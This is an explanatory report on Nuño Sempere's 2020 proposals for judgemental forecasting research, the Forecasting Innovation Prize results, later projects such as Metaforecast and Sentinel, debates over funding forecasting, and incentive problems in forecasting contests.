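# Nuño Sempere's 2020 proposals for forecasting research

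## What did Sempere propose in 2020, and where?

Judgemental forecasting means putting probabilities on future events by weighing evidence, without relying on a statistical model alone. It suits questions with little data, such as whether a government will fall this year or a company will keep a promise. In late 2020, the forecaster and researcher Nuño Sempere published two lists of work that people in this field could take on. The first, from September, is a bare list of 24 projects. The second, which Sempere wrote with Ozzie Gooen, is part of the November announcement of a small research prize.

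Sempere wrote a monthly newsletter on forecasting and worked at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which funded the prize. At the end of 2020 he held first place on CSET-Foretell, a forecasting site for questions about technology and security. He later forecast mostly with a team called Samotsvety. He writes on his profile page that he now runs Sentinel, a group that tries to anticipate large-scale risks.

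### Questions, platforms and scores

Much of this forecasting happens on online platforms. Metaculus, one of the best known, collects probabilities from its users and publishes their median, giving recent forecasts more weight. On prediction markets, people instead trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a chance of roughly 70%. Once the outcome of a Metaculus question is clear, administrators "resolve" it by deciding the answer under the question's written rules. If nobody can establish what happened, they declare the question ambiguous, and if one of its assumptions did not hold, they annul it. Nobody gets a score in either case.

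The Brier score, a common score for yes-or-no forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. A forecaster who believes 70% and says 70% therefore expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 90% instead raises the expected score to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as answering 50% to every question. In general, a forecaster who believes p and reports q expects a score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest only when q equals p. Statisticians call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe.

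Real scores are often closer to 0.25 than newcomers expect. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, reported a score of 0.217 across 743 predictions by its staff. The staff were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 60% chance happened about 60% of the time, but they were overconfident at 90% or above. A prominent American model of COVID-19 deaths was much worse calibrated, according to an assessment quoted in *2020: Forecasting in Review* (Sempere, 2021). For 45.7% of the predictions the model produced in the last week of March 2020, the true figure fell outside the range that should have contained it 95% of the time.

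A single resolved question provides very little evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose the true chance is 70% on every question in a set, and one forecaster always answers 70% while another always answers 60%. The better forecaster's advantage averages 0.01 per question, which is much smaller than the variation due to luck. It takes about 340 questions for the expected advantage to reach twice its standard error. Platforms therefore need people to write a great many questions.

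The same review describes the state of forecasting when Sempere drew up the lists. Metaculus ran several COVID-19 tournaments, and in one comparison its forecasters generally did better than infectious-disease experts. Replication Markets, where people bet on whether scientific findings would hold up, awarded more than $100,000 in prizes over the year. The US election brought a surge of money to markets that run on cryptocurrency, but a crypto market meant to produce public information about COVID-19 never attracted enough trading to be reliable. Sempere also tried the language model GPT-3 as a forecaster and found its predictions "pretty terrible", and both of the 2020 lists involve forecasting by people.

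### The documents

The earlier list, *List of forecasting projects* (Sempere, 2020), is in the public repository of Sempere's website and is dated 29 September 2020. It describes each of 24 projects in a line or two and gives reasons for some of them. About 19 minutes later, Sempere cut nearly all the reasons but kept every project, so the first version is more informative.

Gooen and Sempere published the later list in *Announcing the Forecasting Innovation Prize* on 15 November 2020. They posted it on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, and on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. They credit two of the ideas to fellow judges, but there is no way to tell which of the others were Sempere's and which were Gooen's.

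No post called "Prioritization Research for Forecasting" appears in Sempere's own index, *In 2020…*, or in the list of his posts on the EA Forum. It is also not in *A central directory for open research questions* (Aird, 2020), which Michael Aird compiled on the forum and updated until the end of 2022.

### The September list

Seven of the 24 projects would have had forecasters work on questions that donors and charities care about. The first starts from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book in which the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chances of various existential risks, meaning events that would destroy humanity's long-term potential. Ord put the total risk over the next hundred years at one in six. Sempere wanted forecasters to read the book and then make their own estimates, which would give some idea of how much the figures depended on Ord's judgement. The order of reading and estimating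 would matter, because forecasters who have just read a number tend to move towards it. In a related project, forecasters would put serious effort into Metaculus's Ragnarök series, a set of questions about global catastrophes that dates from 2018.

Those probabilities could also be used in the economist Philip Trammell's model of when a patient philanthropist, who cares about benefits far in the future as well as those today, should spend money and when to invest it for later. Sempere described some of the model's inputs as "very much up in the air", and forecasters could estimate existential risk, among other inputs. As an invented example, if the yearly chance of a catastrophe that ends everything is 0.2%, there is about a 90% chance that money invested for 50 years could still be used to help the world. At 1% a year, the chance falls to about 60%, which weakens the case for waiting.

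The other questions in this group are closer to daily charity work. Large food companies had made pledges about the treatment of broiler chickens, which are raised for meat. If forecasters could tell which companies were likely to break these pledges, campaigners would know where to direct their outreach. Sempere also proposed predicting which applications the EA Funds would approve, which ideas from charity incubators would succeed, and how much good individual altruistic projects would do. He already had "a small demo" of the last, probably the experiment with ten forecasters published that November as Sempere (2020), *Predicting the value of small altruistic projects*.

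Six projects concern forecasting itself. One would measure how accuracy depends on the time or money spent on a forecast, which would help buyers of forecasts decide whether to fund more questions or more work on each one. Another would reward forecasters by their Shapley values, a way of dividing credit for a joint result, and a third would estimate how valuable the questions already on the platforms were. Sempere also suggested a "calibration hall of fame/shame" for researchers' past forecasts. This would help readers decide whom to trust, although it could only cover researchers who had made predictions definite enough to check. The last two projects were write-ups of case studies in forecasting and of the lessons from EpidemicForecasting, a group that had worked on the spread of COVID-19.

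Sempere also proposed four services: a rapid-response forecasting hotline for the EA community, forecasts on demand for research teams, forecasting for policy advocates, and consulting and training around Foretold, a platform that Gooen had built. He did not explain any of them, but they would fill a clear gap in what public platforms offer. On a public platform, moderators have to approve a question and then volunteers have to take an interest in it. An organisation facing a decision next week cannot count on either, and its question may be too narrow or too confidential to post.

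The last seven projects would support existing platforms or raise the standing of forecasting more generally. Sempere wanted to pay forecasters to work on existing platforms, and to suggest questions "with an altruistic bent" to Good Judgment Open, which often accepted outside suggestions. He also wanted more interesting markets on Augur, a prediction market that runs on a blockchain. Augur would have been an awkward place to start because, by his later account, transaction fees had at first priced out small traders. His other proposals included joining an open-source intelligence project, which would draw conclusions from public information, and achieving some visible success for forecasting in the EA community.

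Two of the seven concern the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University think tank that ran Foretell, a site where a crowd forecast near-term events that bear on technology and security policy. In January 2022 Foretell became part of INFER, a larger programme for the US government, according to CSET's *Forecasting U.S.-China Decoupling in the Semiconductor Industry*. In September 2020 Sempere thought that CSET seemed "a little bit confused/lost", and that it needed someone to talk to it and more forecasters before it could give policymakers anything useful. By the following January he thought better of the staff and called Foretell's researchers "gratifyingly superb" at breaking big questions into pieces that people could forecast, though by then he was also at the top of their leaderboard.

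### The November research areas

Lists like this have a poor record of getting anyone to do the work. In an April 2020 comment on Aird's directory, Edo Arad wrote that nobody had yet been in touch about taking on a project from a similar list. Arad attributed this to people finding it hard to stay motivated when they work alone on somebody else's problem. At the end of 2021, Aird still knew of no one who had definitely picked a project from the directory and finished it.

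The prize was an attempt to do better by offering money and recognition. It offered $1,000 in total, with at least $500 for the winner, for work posted publicly before 1 January 2021. Six judges, including Gooen and Sempere, would assess entries on importance, novelty and presentation. When a reader proposed admitting older posts too, Gooen hesitated, because one of the main reasons for the prize was to find out whether it would lead people to write more. Sempere (2021) reported in *Forecasting Prize Results* that the prize drew ten entries.

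Gooen and Sempere suggested nine areas of work and noted that a set of good comments on other people's posts could also win. They listed "operationalizing" first, which means turning a vague question into one with a date and exact rules for deciding the answer. They called the shortage of such questions a significant bottleneck and said good ones are "surprisingly difficult" to write. They cited the Ragnarök series and Metaculus's series on animal welfare as models. Under the same heading, they also suggested forecastable warning signs of artificial general intelligence and a group of questions that would work as a kind of stock index for AI.

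In several other areas, Gooen and Sempere proposed small practical efforts. People could use forecasts in their own decisions, such as which research document to write next, and report how it went. They could also apply forecasting methods to new subjects, or build tools. One suggested tool was a calculator for Bayes' rule, which combines pieces of evidence by multiplying odds. For example, an event with a 20% chance has odds of 1 to 4. Evidence that is three times as likely to appear if the event will happen as if it won't raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. A second, independent piece that is twice as likely raises them to 6 to 4, or 60%. Another suggested tool was a calculator for Laplace's law, a rule of thumb for events with a short history. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule gives it a chance of (s + 1)/(n + 2) next time, so an event that has not occurred in ten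 years gets 1/12, about 8%, for the eleventh.

They also wanted models that split a hard question into smaller ones, and gave Foretell as their example. CSET staff used the platform to break the question "What is the future of the DOD-Silicon Valley relationship?" (DOD is the US Department of Defense) into measurable components. They put these to the crowd, partly to settle disagreements among experts. The method lets people who disagree about the large question watch the small ones resolve. It depends on the components bearing on the large question, which scores on the individual questions can't confirm.

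The more scholarly suggestions were new theoretical schemes, overviews of past research and tournaments, and probabilities from expert forecasters on useful questions, such as the risks in *The Precipice*. Gooen and Sempere also asked for explanations of odd behaviour in existing markets, and passed on a puzzle from Eric Neyman, one of the judges. PredictIt, an American political betting site, charged fees and capped trades at $850. Its strange prices were usually explained by informed traders being unable to bet enough to correct them. Yet FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had no such cap and showed similar prices. Either PredictIt's prices were more sensible than most experts thought, or something else was keeping informed traders away from FTX. In his review of the year, Sempere noted that contracts on a Biden victory still cost 90 to 92 cents on the crypto market Polymarket after the election,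 when he thought 99% or more was reasonable. A buyer at 91 cents stood to gain about 10%, but moving money in and out of that market was expensive, which may explain part of the gap.

### Turning a vague question into one that resolves

The claim about a bottleneck came without figures, but a real bet illustrates it. If two people are asked whether lab-grown meat will soon be on sale, they could give the same probability and mean different things, because "soon" has no date and "on sale" could cover a single tasting event. A bet made in 2016 was much more exact. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts that it depended on whether a restaurant regularly sold an item made primarily from a cultured animal product for less than $100. Near the end of 2021 it was still unclear who had won, because nobody had settled what "regularly", "sells" or "restaurant" meant. An arbiter eventually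 had to rule on the dispute and tighten the terms.

A stricter version might read as follows:

> In 2021, will any one business that serves meals to the public sell, on at least 30 days and at a menu price below $100, a dish in which cells grown outside an animal make up more than half the weight? It resolves Yes if the business or a national newspaper reports this by 31 January 2022, and No otherwise.

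The newer wording gives a number of days instead of "regularly", and its reference to the public excludes a private tasting but includes a food truck. It also names sources and ends with an "otherwise" clause, which settle the question if nothing is reported, a case the older wording would have left open. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* also require the title to match the rules, so that a forecaster who reads only the title does not answer a different question.

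A precise question can still miss what its writer wanted to know. If cultured meat filled the supermarkets in 2021 but no restaurant served it, the stricter question would resolve No. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, counts such mismatches as failures too, because the question no longer captures the uncertainty that mattered. Metaculus's own example has the same weakness. On its help page, Metaculus rejects "When will the United States collapse?" as too ambiguous and suggests asking for the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. That question will resolve cleanly, but a country can lose points for civil liberties without coming near collapse. Most of the work in writing a question is finding something that is both checkable and close to what one wanted to know, and this usually takes someone who knows the subject.

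Metaculus has since reported that it receives a large volume of question submissions, many of them interesting and well written, and approves only as many as its forecasters can give proper attention. The platform therefore seems to be shorter of forecasters' time than of questions in general. Gooen and Sempere's claim that questions are a bottleneck is more plausible for the important domains they were writing about, but neither they nor Metaculus gave a count.

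### Two lists without a ranking

Both lists include new estimates of the risks in *The Precipice*, refer to the Ragnarök questions, and allow for reviews of past experience. They differ mainly in whom they would suit. A hotline or a scheme to pay forecasters needs staff and a budget, whereas one person with a few free weeks before the deadline could take on most of the November areas. The lists also differ on AI. The September list has no project specifically about it, although Ord's risks include AI and Foretell covered emerging technology. The November list has the two suggestions about warning signs and an index, and cites a discussion thread in which the research organisation Ought collected forecasts of AI timelines.

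In August 2020, Aird (2020) had asked in *How valuable would more academic research on forecasting be?* how accuracy changes when the event is 20 years away instead of six months, and whether people who do well on short-range questions still outperform others on long-range ones. Neither of Sempere's lists covers these questions, but the projects on existential risk depend on the answers, since nobody can score a forecast about the next hundred years in time to learn from it.

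Neither list ranks its items or estimates what any of them would cost or achieve, so a reader couldn't use them to choose between, say, building a Laplace calculator and recruiting forecasters for CSET. "Prioritization" can therefore describe some of the proposals, but not the lists themselves. Estimating the value of the questions on Metaculus is prioritization research, because the result would show where forecasters' time does the most good. The chicken pledges and Trammell's model instead involve using forecasts to set priorities outside forecasting. The closest either list comes to setting a priority among the projects is the remark about the bottleneck, which appears at the top of the November list.

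## Which of the proposed projects were carried out?

Sempere carried out at least one of the September projects himself, estimating the value of the questions on Metaculus. His index *In 2021* includes the resulting post, "An estimate of the value of Metaculus questions", from October 2021. Some of his other work is close to the November areas. His longer index, *Forecasting*, lists a January 2023 experiment on how Laplace's rule performs in practice. These examples are weak evidence about whether a published list gets other people to act, because Sempere was returning to his own interests. The prize is better evidence, because he kept track of what had prompted the entries.

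### What the prize brought in

Gooen and Sempere had planned to pick two to five winners and to give the best entry at least $500. Instead, nine of the ten entries won prizes totaling $1,020, and the two largest were $250 each. The tenth had flaws, and its author asked the judges not to mention it until it was fixed. Each judge recommended a sum for every entry, and the award was the average of those sums, so an entry could reach $500 only if the judges were nearly unanimous about it.

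According to Sempere, the prize prompted only three of the ten entries. He found the other seven by browsing the EA Forum and LessWrong, and asked the people who wrote them to submit them. Most of the money therefore probably rewarded work that people would have done anyway. Judged as a test of whether a list plus money produces research, the prize produced three posts in about six weeks, and Sempere did not report whether their topics came from the list.

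One of the two top entries described an app for forecasting COVID-19, which its author had built during a PhD. Users could predict several points on a curve of future cases and say how sure they were of each, and the judges knew of no other app that made this convenient. The author submitted the crowd's forecasts to a project that compared predictions for Germany and Poland. They did surprisingly well against other groups' forecasts. But when the post appeared, neither the crowd nor any other group had beaten a model that assumed cases would stay constant over the next four weeks.

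The other top entry considered the effects of building forecasting into social media platforms. The judges thought this could greatly affect how information spreads, but its feasibility was very unclear, and the results put the chance below 1%. The authors had also overlooked Forecast, an app that Facebook already ran.

| Entry | Award | Judges' rating (thousandths of a QARP) |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd-forecasting COVID-19 | $250 | 32 |
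| Incentivizing forecasting via social media | $250 | 12 |
| Central Limit Theorem investigation | $120 | 17 |
| Forecasting of Priorities (Czech Priorities) | $90 | 8 |
| One's Future Behavior as a Domain of Calibration | $80 | 7 |
| What to do about short AI timelines? | $70 | 8 |
| How might better collective decision-making backfire? | $60 | 5 |
| The Fermi Paradox has not been dissolved | $50 | 16 |
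| The First Sample Gives the Most Information | $50 | 3 |

None of these nine was a set of precise forecasting questions, although Gooen and Sempere had put such questions at the top of their list. The entry from Czech Priorities came closest to influencing a government. The group had apparently secured two large state grants and official interest in its findings. The judges thought the entry could have won with a less messy design. The group wanted people to predict which priorities a panel of experts would choose, so whoever picked the experts could steer the outcome.

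The last column of the table gives ratings in thousandths of a quality-adjusted research paper (QARP), an experimental unit. A rating of 100 corresponds to "a fairly valuable paper". The nine ratings add up to 108, so the judges valued all the entries together at about one such paper. If the three entries that were written because of the prize are among these nine, the prize added between 15 and 65 thousandths of a QARP, depending on which three they were. It required $1,020 and the time of six judges, who read every entry and then met to discuss their disagreements. Sempere later wondered whether six judges had been too many.

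These figures are very rough. The judges weren't sure the scale was well defined, and they trusted their comparisons between entries much more than the absolute numbers. The awards did not follow the ratings closely. The post on the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations) received about $3 per thousandth, and the one on social media about $21, mainly because the judges paid less for work with little connection to forecasting.

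### Why people rarely pick projects from lists

Three new posts may be a good result for a list of this kind. Aird's directory was far larger, and he called its apparent lack of use "kinda surprising and sad". Two other well-received collections of research questions had drawn on it, but Aird saw no clear results from those either. In 2020 he had guessed that some curious people with free time wouldn't need pay or an organisation's support. By the end of 2021 he had given up on a planned database of projects and was putting his effort into mentorship, training programmes and larger research organisations.

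Arad mentioned that people have trouble working alone on somebody else's problem, and that even a small research contribution can be intimidating and time-consuming. Arad thought that recognition, useful skills and company could make up for the intimidation and the time. The prize offered recognition and a little money, but no colleagues and no organisation waiting for the answer. Arad had also gone through a list in person with people who wanted a research project, with very limited success. This is stronger evidence than Aird hearing nothing back, since someone who takes an idea from a list has no particular reason to tell its compiler.

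In January 2022, Peter Slattery wrote that he returned to the directory from time to time to decide what to research next, and that it may have helped bring about "a lot of good outcomes". Aird's search for completed projects would miss this kind of influence.

### Tools and grants

The tools that followed the lists are less clearly connected to them. Metaforecast, which Sempere launched in March 2021, is a search engine for forecasts. Someone who types in "semiconductors" gets the relevant probabilities from various prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Metaforecast helps people find existing forecasts, whereas the 2020 proposals were mostly about producing new ones. The September list doesn't include a search engine, and the November list includes only a general call for tools.

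The blog Astral Codex Ten awarded $10,000 for Sempere's work on Metaforecast through its grants programme, according to *ACX Grants Results*. It later scored the project 8 out of 10 in *ACX Grants Project Updates*, compared with 4 for a climate project whose bill had died in a Nebraska committee. In March 2025 QURI closed the site's separate code repository. According to a notice on QURI's *Metaforecast* page, the code had been moved in with that of Squiggle, another QURI project, to make it easier to maintain. This suggests a small team rather than a closure, but it does not establish that the site was still up to date in 2026.

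Squiggle is a programming language that calculates quick estimates from uncertain numbers. For example, suppose someone is 90% confident that a new tool will have between 100 and 1,000 users, and 90% confident that it will save each of them between 1 and 10 hours. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives a total of 100 to 10,000 hours, which is too wide for a 90% range because the two numbers are unlikely to both be extreme in the same direction. If they are independent and their logarithms follow bell curves, the 90% range for the total is about 200 to 5,100 hours.

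Sempere worked on Squiggle, an estimation language, but was "unsatisfied with it", tried many other languages and wrote his own version in C. The 2020 lists don't mention an estimation language, and Sempere's indexes don't link Squiggle to them. Gooen was still running QURI in November 2025, mostly alone.

The clearest link is in a small grants programme from 2022. An anonymous donor had given $10,000 for projects that readers of Sempere's newsletter might propose. *We are giving $10k as forecasting micro-grants* (Yagudin and Sempere, 2022) included, among its examples of what they would like to fund, work as good as that in the prize results or in "some possible research areas", probably the November list. It also suggested estimating the accuracy of many public figures, which resembles the "calibration hall of fame/shame" of September 2020. The donor later increased the sum, and the first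 $5,000 went to Clay Graubard for journalism with explicit probabilities about the invasion of Ukraine. Graubard was already working on this urgent subject, so the grant avoided the problem Arad had described.

### Sentinel and the hotline

At first glance, Sentinel, which Sempere now runs, resembles the "Rapid Response EA Forecasting Hotline" from the September list. Its forecasters watch the news for signs of global catastrophes and publish a weekly brief. In August 2025, for example, they put the chance of a ceasefire in Ukraine by 1 October at 27% before Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Alaska, and at 9% afterwards. According to the *Sentinel Funding Memo*, the forecasters are also supposed to alert a reserve team when a risk looks high enough, so that the team can act quickly.

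Sempere gives a different origin and doesn't mention the hotline. Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech had proposed a larger and more prestigious emergency team called ALERT, which never came together. ALERT was inspired by EpidemicForecasting, the COVID-19 group that Sempere had taken part in and whose lessons he had wanted to write down in 2020. In *History and origins of the Sentinel project*, Sempere recalls that he and Misha Yagudin saw the Russian invasion of Ukraine coming about two weeks ahead. They made around $19,000 on prediction markets, but were disappointed that they hadn't been able to help enough people leave Russia or Ukraine. This was one reason he revived ALERT in a cheaper form.

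Unlike a hotline, which answers questions from people who already want the answers, Sentinel chooses its own questions and then has to find people who will act on the answers. It had warning of Iran's strikes on Israel both a week and a day before, and partially convened its reserve team, but took no action. In November 2025, Rai and Sempere (2025) reported in *Sentinel* that they had raised $700,000 of a budget of about $1.6 million. The group's website was still online in July 2026, advertising the weekly brief and describing the reserve team as "somewhat inactive".

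### Do the forecasts change any decisions?

Sentinel's difficulty is common in forecasting. Eli Lifland, a forecaster affiliated with Samotsvety, has argued that a crowd's forecast is useful only if somebody writes a question that bears on an important decision, forecasters answer it well enough to be trusted, and decision-makers are willing to listen. Many people in the field blame decision-makers' unwillingness to listen. Lifland doubted that this was the main problem within effective altruism, because he had seen interested organisations fail to get forecasts they could use.

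Metaculus had hosted a well-funded tournament on AI progress, but each question attracted only 25 to 35 forecasters, who wrote few comments. A set of questions on animal welfare did little better, and most of the comments came from the questions' author. Lifland suspected that most participants were skimming the questions and making small adjustments to the existing forecast.

The platforms' incentives help explain this. Metaculus's leaderboard rewarded people for spending a little time on many questions. Lifland spent several months forecasting everything due to resolve within a year and a half, and later decided he should have studied a few important questions in depth. Explaining one's reasoning also hurt a forecaster's chances of winning, because others then moved towards the same answer.

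If Lifland is right, the shortage of well-defined questions that Gooen and Sempere described in 2020 is only part of the problem, because adding questions would leave fewer forecasters for each one. Lifland suggested instead finding two people who expect very different futures and looking for something in the next year or two on which their predictions differ. There have been some successes, such as a Metaculus tournament that supported the Virginia Department of Health during the pandemic.

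In February 2024, Benjamin Tereick (2024) announced in *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* that forecasting was now an official funding area. Lifland replied that the platforms Open Philanthropy had supported seemed "underwhelming" for their cost, judging by what the public could see. Metaculus alone had received $8.5 million in two grants. Lifland also thought that most forecasting grants did much less good than grants for AI safety, and that people in effective altruism overrated successful forecasters. Deciding whether to fund a charity also involves making a forecast, and few people would expect a generalist with a good track record to do it better than an experienced grantmaker.

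Gooen agreed with much of this. He was not impressed by the typical project either, and estimated that at least 95% of Manifold, a popular prediction market site, was not useful. But he counted perhaps 30 full-time people in the parts of the field that effective altruists might fund, and thought a selective funder could make the field much better within three to ten years. He also said that forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Samotsvety had been valuable for decisions within effective altruism. Lifland replied that he would love this to be true and that a compelling analysis could change his mind. Gooen then compared forecasting to accounting, which seldom leads to one large, clear decision but steers an organisation in a better direction.

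They also disagreed about how to find out which kinds of work deserve priority. With $50 million to spend, Gooen would have started with research on that question, since a few years of experiments would not settle whether to invest in, say, forecasting or rationality training. Lifland expected to learn more by trying things and adjusting. The 2020 prize slightly supports Lifland's approach, because it showed within weeks how few people would respond to an announcement. But it could not have shown whether their work was worth more than something outside forecasting, which is the sort of comparison Gooen had in mind.

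Lifland soon added that his tone had been too harsh and that he was not confident the programme shouldn't exist. After he and Gooen recorded a conversation, published as Gooen and Lifland (2024), *Is Forecasting a Promising EA Cause Area?*, he also softened a comparison between forecasting events and waiting for them to happen. He stressed that making a forecast forces people to think hard about the future and helps them interpret events when they come. Tereick conceded that judgemental forecasting had been less successful than one might have expected ten years earlier. But he pointed out that it accounted for only about 1% of Open Philanthropy's spending, so it didn't have to become a huge industry to be worth the money.

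In October 2025 Sempere wrote in *NunoSempere's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts, that people who build forecasting tools often neglect distribution and will probably fail because too few people use what they make. Asked for examples, he named Squiggle and RoastMyPost. Gooen replied that this felt "highly targeted", and that it was hard to make technical progress, run a nonprofit and do outreach with a team that was mainly just him. Sempere answered that he really liked the work and wished more people knew about it, since that would bring in more resources. The criticism also applies to Sempere's own group, Sentinel, whose website lists distribution first among its bottlenecks.

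Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, although it still makes some forecasting grants through other funds. Soon afterwards, Marcus Abramovitch estimated in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026) that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, including on Squiggle, without any tangible gains. Abramovitch had been the top forecaster on Manifold for about a year and had come to see it mainly as an enjoyable game.

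A representative of the Swift Centre, which does forecasting for organisations, replied that the centre had not received the millions Abramovitch attributed to it, and Abramovitch promised a correction. The representative agreed that funders had spent too much on platforms and research, but said they had never properly funded work to help decision-makers use forecasts. A grant investigator at the charity Founders Pledge thought the probabilities might not be the main benefit of forecasting. The investigator argued that no important institution would respond differently to 63% and 65%, but that staff who have to agree on a forecast also have to write clear questions and discuss their disagreements openly.

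The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute said that its work had informed AI companies' safety policies and American national security officials, mostly in ways it could not make public, so outsiders can't check those cases. In the one public example the institute gave, its forecasts had partly inspired a call for proposals on better AI benchmarks from Coefficient Giving, one of the institute's main funders.

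## How can one tell which questions are worth forecasting, and how should forecasters be rewarded?

The value of a forecast depends on what somebody would do differently after seeing it. Suppose a funder is considering a grant that yields +10 if some condition X holds and −10 if it doesn't, and thinks X has a 50% chance. Making the grant without a forecast is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, the same as declining it. Suppose the funder can first get a forecast, which is equally likely to be 70% or 30%. At 70% the grant is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so the funder makes it. At 30% it is worth −4, so the funder declines and gets 0. The forecast therefore adds the average of 4 and 0, which is 2. A perfect forecast would avoid every loss and add 5. Decision theorists call this gain the value of information, and it is the most the funder should pay for the forecast.

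If the possible loss were 2 instead of 10, the same forecast would be worth nothing. Even at 30% the grant would have an expected value of 1.6, so the funder would make it whatever the forecaster said. Yet the forecast would be just as accurate, with the same expected Brier score. A platform therefore has to know something about the decisions to find its most valuable questions, because accuracy doesn't identify them.

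The people who run public platforms rarely know who is deciding what, so researchers sometimes instead measure how far information moves beliefs. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, asked eight language models to write smaller questions that would shed light on 293 questions from Polymarket. They compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before each smaller question resolved with its average in the 24 hours after, and scored questions too vague to resolve as zero. The best models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing. Newer models may do better, but the measure would still not take the decision into account. In the grant example, the forecast removes about 0.12 bits of uncertainty (a fair coin toss has one bit) whether the possible loss is 10 or 2.

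### Predicting which projects are worth doing

Sempere's own experiment in 2020 started from a decision he faced about how to spend his time. According to *Predicting the value of small altruistic projects*, he collected 75 ideas for small projects and cut them to 20. Ten forecasters then predicted how many upvotes a post about each project would get on the EA Forum or LessWrong. He carried out eight of the projects and published five. The forecasters made 135 predictions, or 246 counting those from bots Sempere set up to represent different points of view.

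| Published project | Median forecast | Upvotes after a month |
|---|---|---|
| Further thoughts on Shapley values | 51 | 31 |
| How long technological projects take | 46 | 49 |
| Accountability in supply chains | 34 | 22 |
| Review of two books on surveys | 35 | 27 |
| Influential literature | 30 | 20 |

The forecasters were too optimistic about four of the five projects, but they ranked them almost correctly, swapping only the top two. A random ordering would do at least this well about 4% of the time. However, the technology project led to two posts, and Sempere counted the one with 49 upvotes, not the one with 20. With the lower figure, the project would have tied for last place and the forecasters' ranking would look much less impressive. Five projects are too few for a firm conclusion, and Sempere called the experiment "very underpowered".

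Upvotes were also a weak measure of value. Sempere rated 25 random EA Forum posts and found that upvotes accounted for about 27% of the variation in his ratings. The supply-chain post probably got fewer upvotes because it appeared on April Fools' Day among joke proposals. In hindsight, he would have asked forecasters to predict scores from several judges and to estimate value per unit of time. One participant tried to influence the choice of projects by entering high predictions for favourites. This is a risk whenever forecasts determine what happens next, because forecasters may care more about the decision than about their score.

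The payouts came to $259, but carrying out the projects took far more of Sempere's time than running the forecasts. Steering him away from one or two weak projects could therefore have made the forecasts worthwhile. He could not tell from the experiment whether they were, because he chose projects mainly to learn whether their value was predictable.

### What are the questions on Metaculus worth?

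A year later Sempere took up another item from the September list in *An estimate of the value of Metaculus questions* (Sempere, 2021). He drew a random sample of 200 questions and rated each one for decision relevance (0 to 4), suitability for forecasters (1 to 4) and scope (from 0.5 for a tiny detail of one organisation to 5 for a global matter). He multiplied the three ratings, so the highest possible score was 80.

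Ten questions reached 80, but most seemed unlikely to influence any decision directly. Some were too narrow, such as the winning time in the women's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Others, such as whether Israel would recognise Palestine by 2070, concerned events so large that Sempere thought no Metaculus reader could affect them. He concluded that the next bottleneck was getting people to act on forecasts, perhaps by approaching particular organisations.

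He then estimated the questions' monetary value. If good forecasts on each of the ten top questions in the sample of 200 were worth $2,000 a year, and the sample was typical of the 1,818 Metaculus questions with more than ten predictions, the top questions in the full set would be worth about $182,000 a year. Assuming that they provided 80% of the total value, all the questions together would be worth roughly $225,000 a year. The $2,000 was a guess for the sake of argument, and the total is proportional to it. Even if the guess is right, sampling error gives the total a 95% range of about $110,000 to $410,000.

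Multiplying the scales also produces odd rankings. A local question that directly changes what a reader does can score at most 4 × 4 × 1 = 16, while a global question with only a remote link to any decision can score 1 × 4 × 5 = 20. Sempere acknowledged the method was inelegant. One commenter found that adding the numbers instead hardly changed the order of the top half, so the choice of scales probably matters more than whether they are multiplied or added.

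A more serious objection is that people can benefit from a forecast of something they can't influence, just as a map that marks booby traps helps a traveller who can't disarm them. A funder can't prevent a war between the United States and China, but the likelihood of one affects many plans. Sempere's footnote about people leaving unstable regions allows for this, though he treated it as a special case. The grant example also supports the objection, since information about X can be valuable to the funder even if the funder has no control over X.

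The rating scale also doesn't account for how much forecasters would add to what the decision-maker already believes. Asking Metaculus users which questions had changed their decisions, as one commenter suggested, would have given better evidence than one person's ratings.

### Why a contest can reward dishonest forecasts

Knowing which questions matter is of little use if forecasters have reasons to misstate their beliefs. Alex Lawsen and Sempere described several such reasons in *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, which they posted on 10 November 2020, five days before the innovation prize was announced. They expanded the post into a paper the following year.

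The simplest problem comes from prizes for the top places. Suppose nine forecasters say 60% on the only question in a contest, and you agree with them. If you also say 60%, you share a ten-way tie. If you say 99%, you win outright whenever the event happens, which by your own estimate is 60% of the time. Your expected Brier score gets worse, from 0.24 to about 0.39, but the contest doesn't reward expected Brier scores. Saying 61% would work just as well if the other nine stay at 60%, but once they also start raising their forecasts, you have to go higher to stay ahead.

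Contestants do think this way. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, run by the data-science site Kaggle, said he modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

Adding questions to a tournament reduces the incentive to distort forecasts, because luck evens out. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a five-question tournament between a forecaster who knew the true distributions and 30 less accurate rivals. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when honest and 17.3% of the time when distorting two answers. With about ten questions, the forecaster gained much less from distorting one answer. But in another simulation, with 30 questions and 100 participants, some forecasters who distorted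 their answers still reached the top five about 15% of the time, compared with about 10% for a perfect, honest forecaster.

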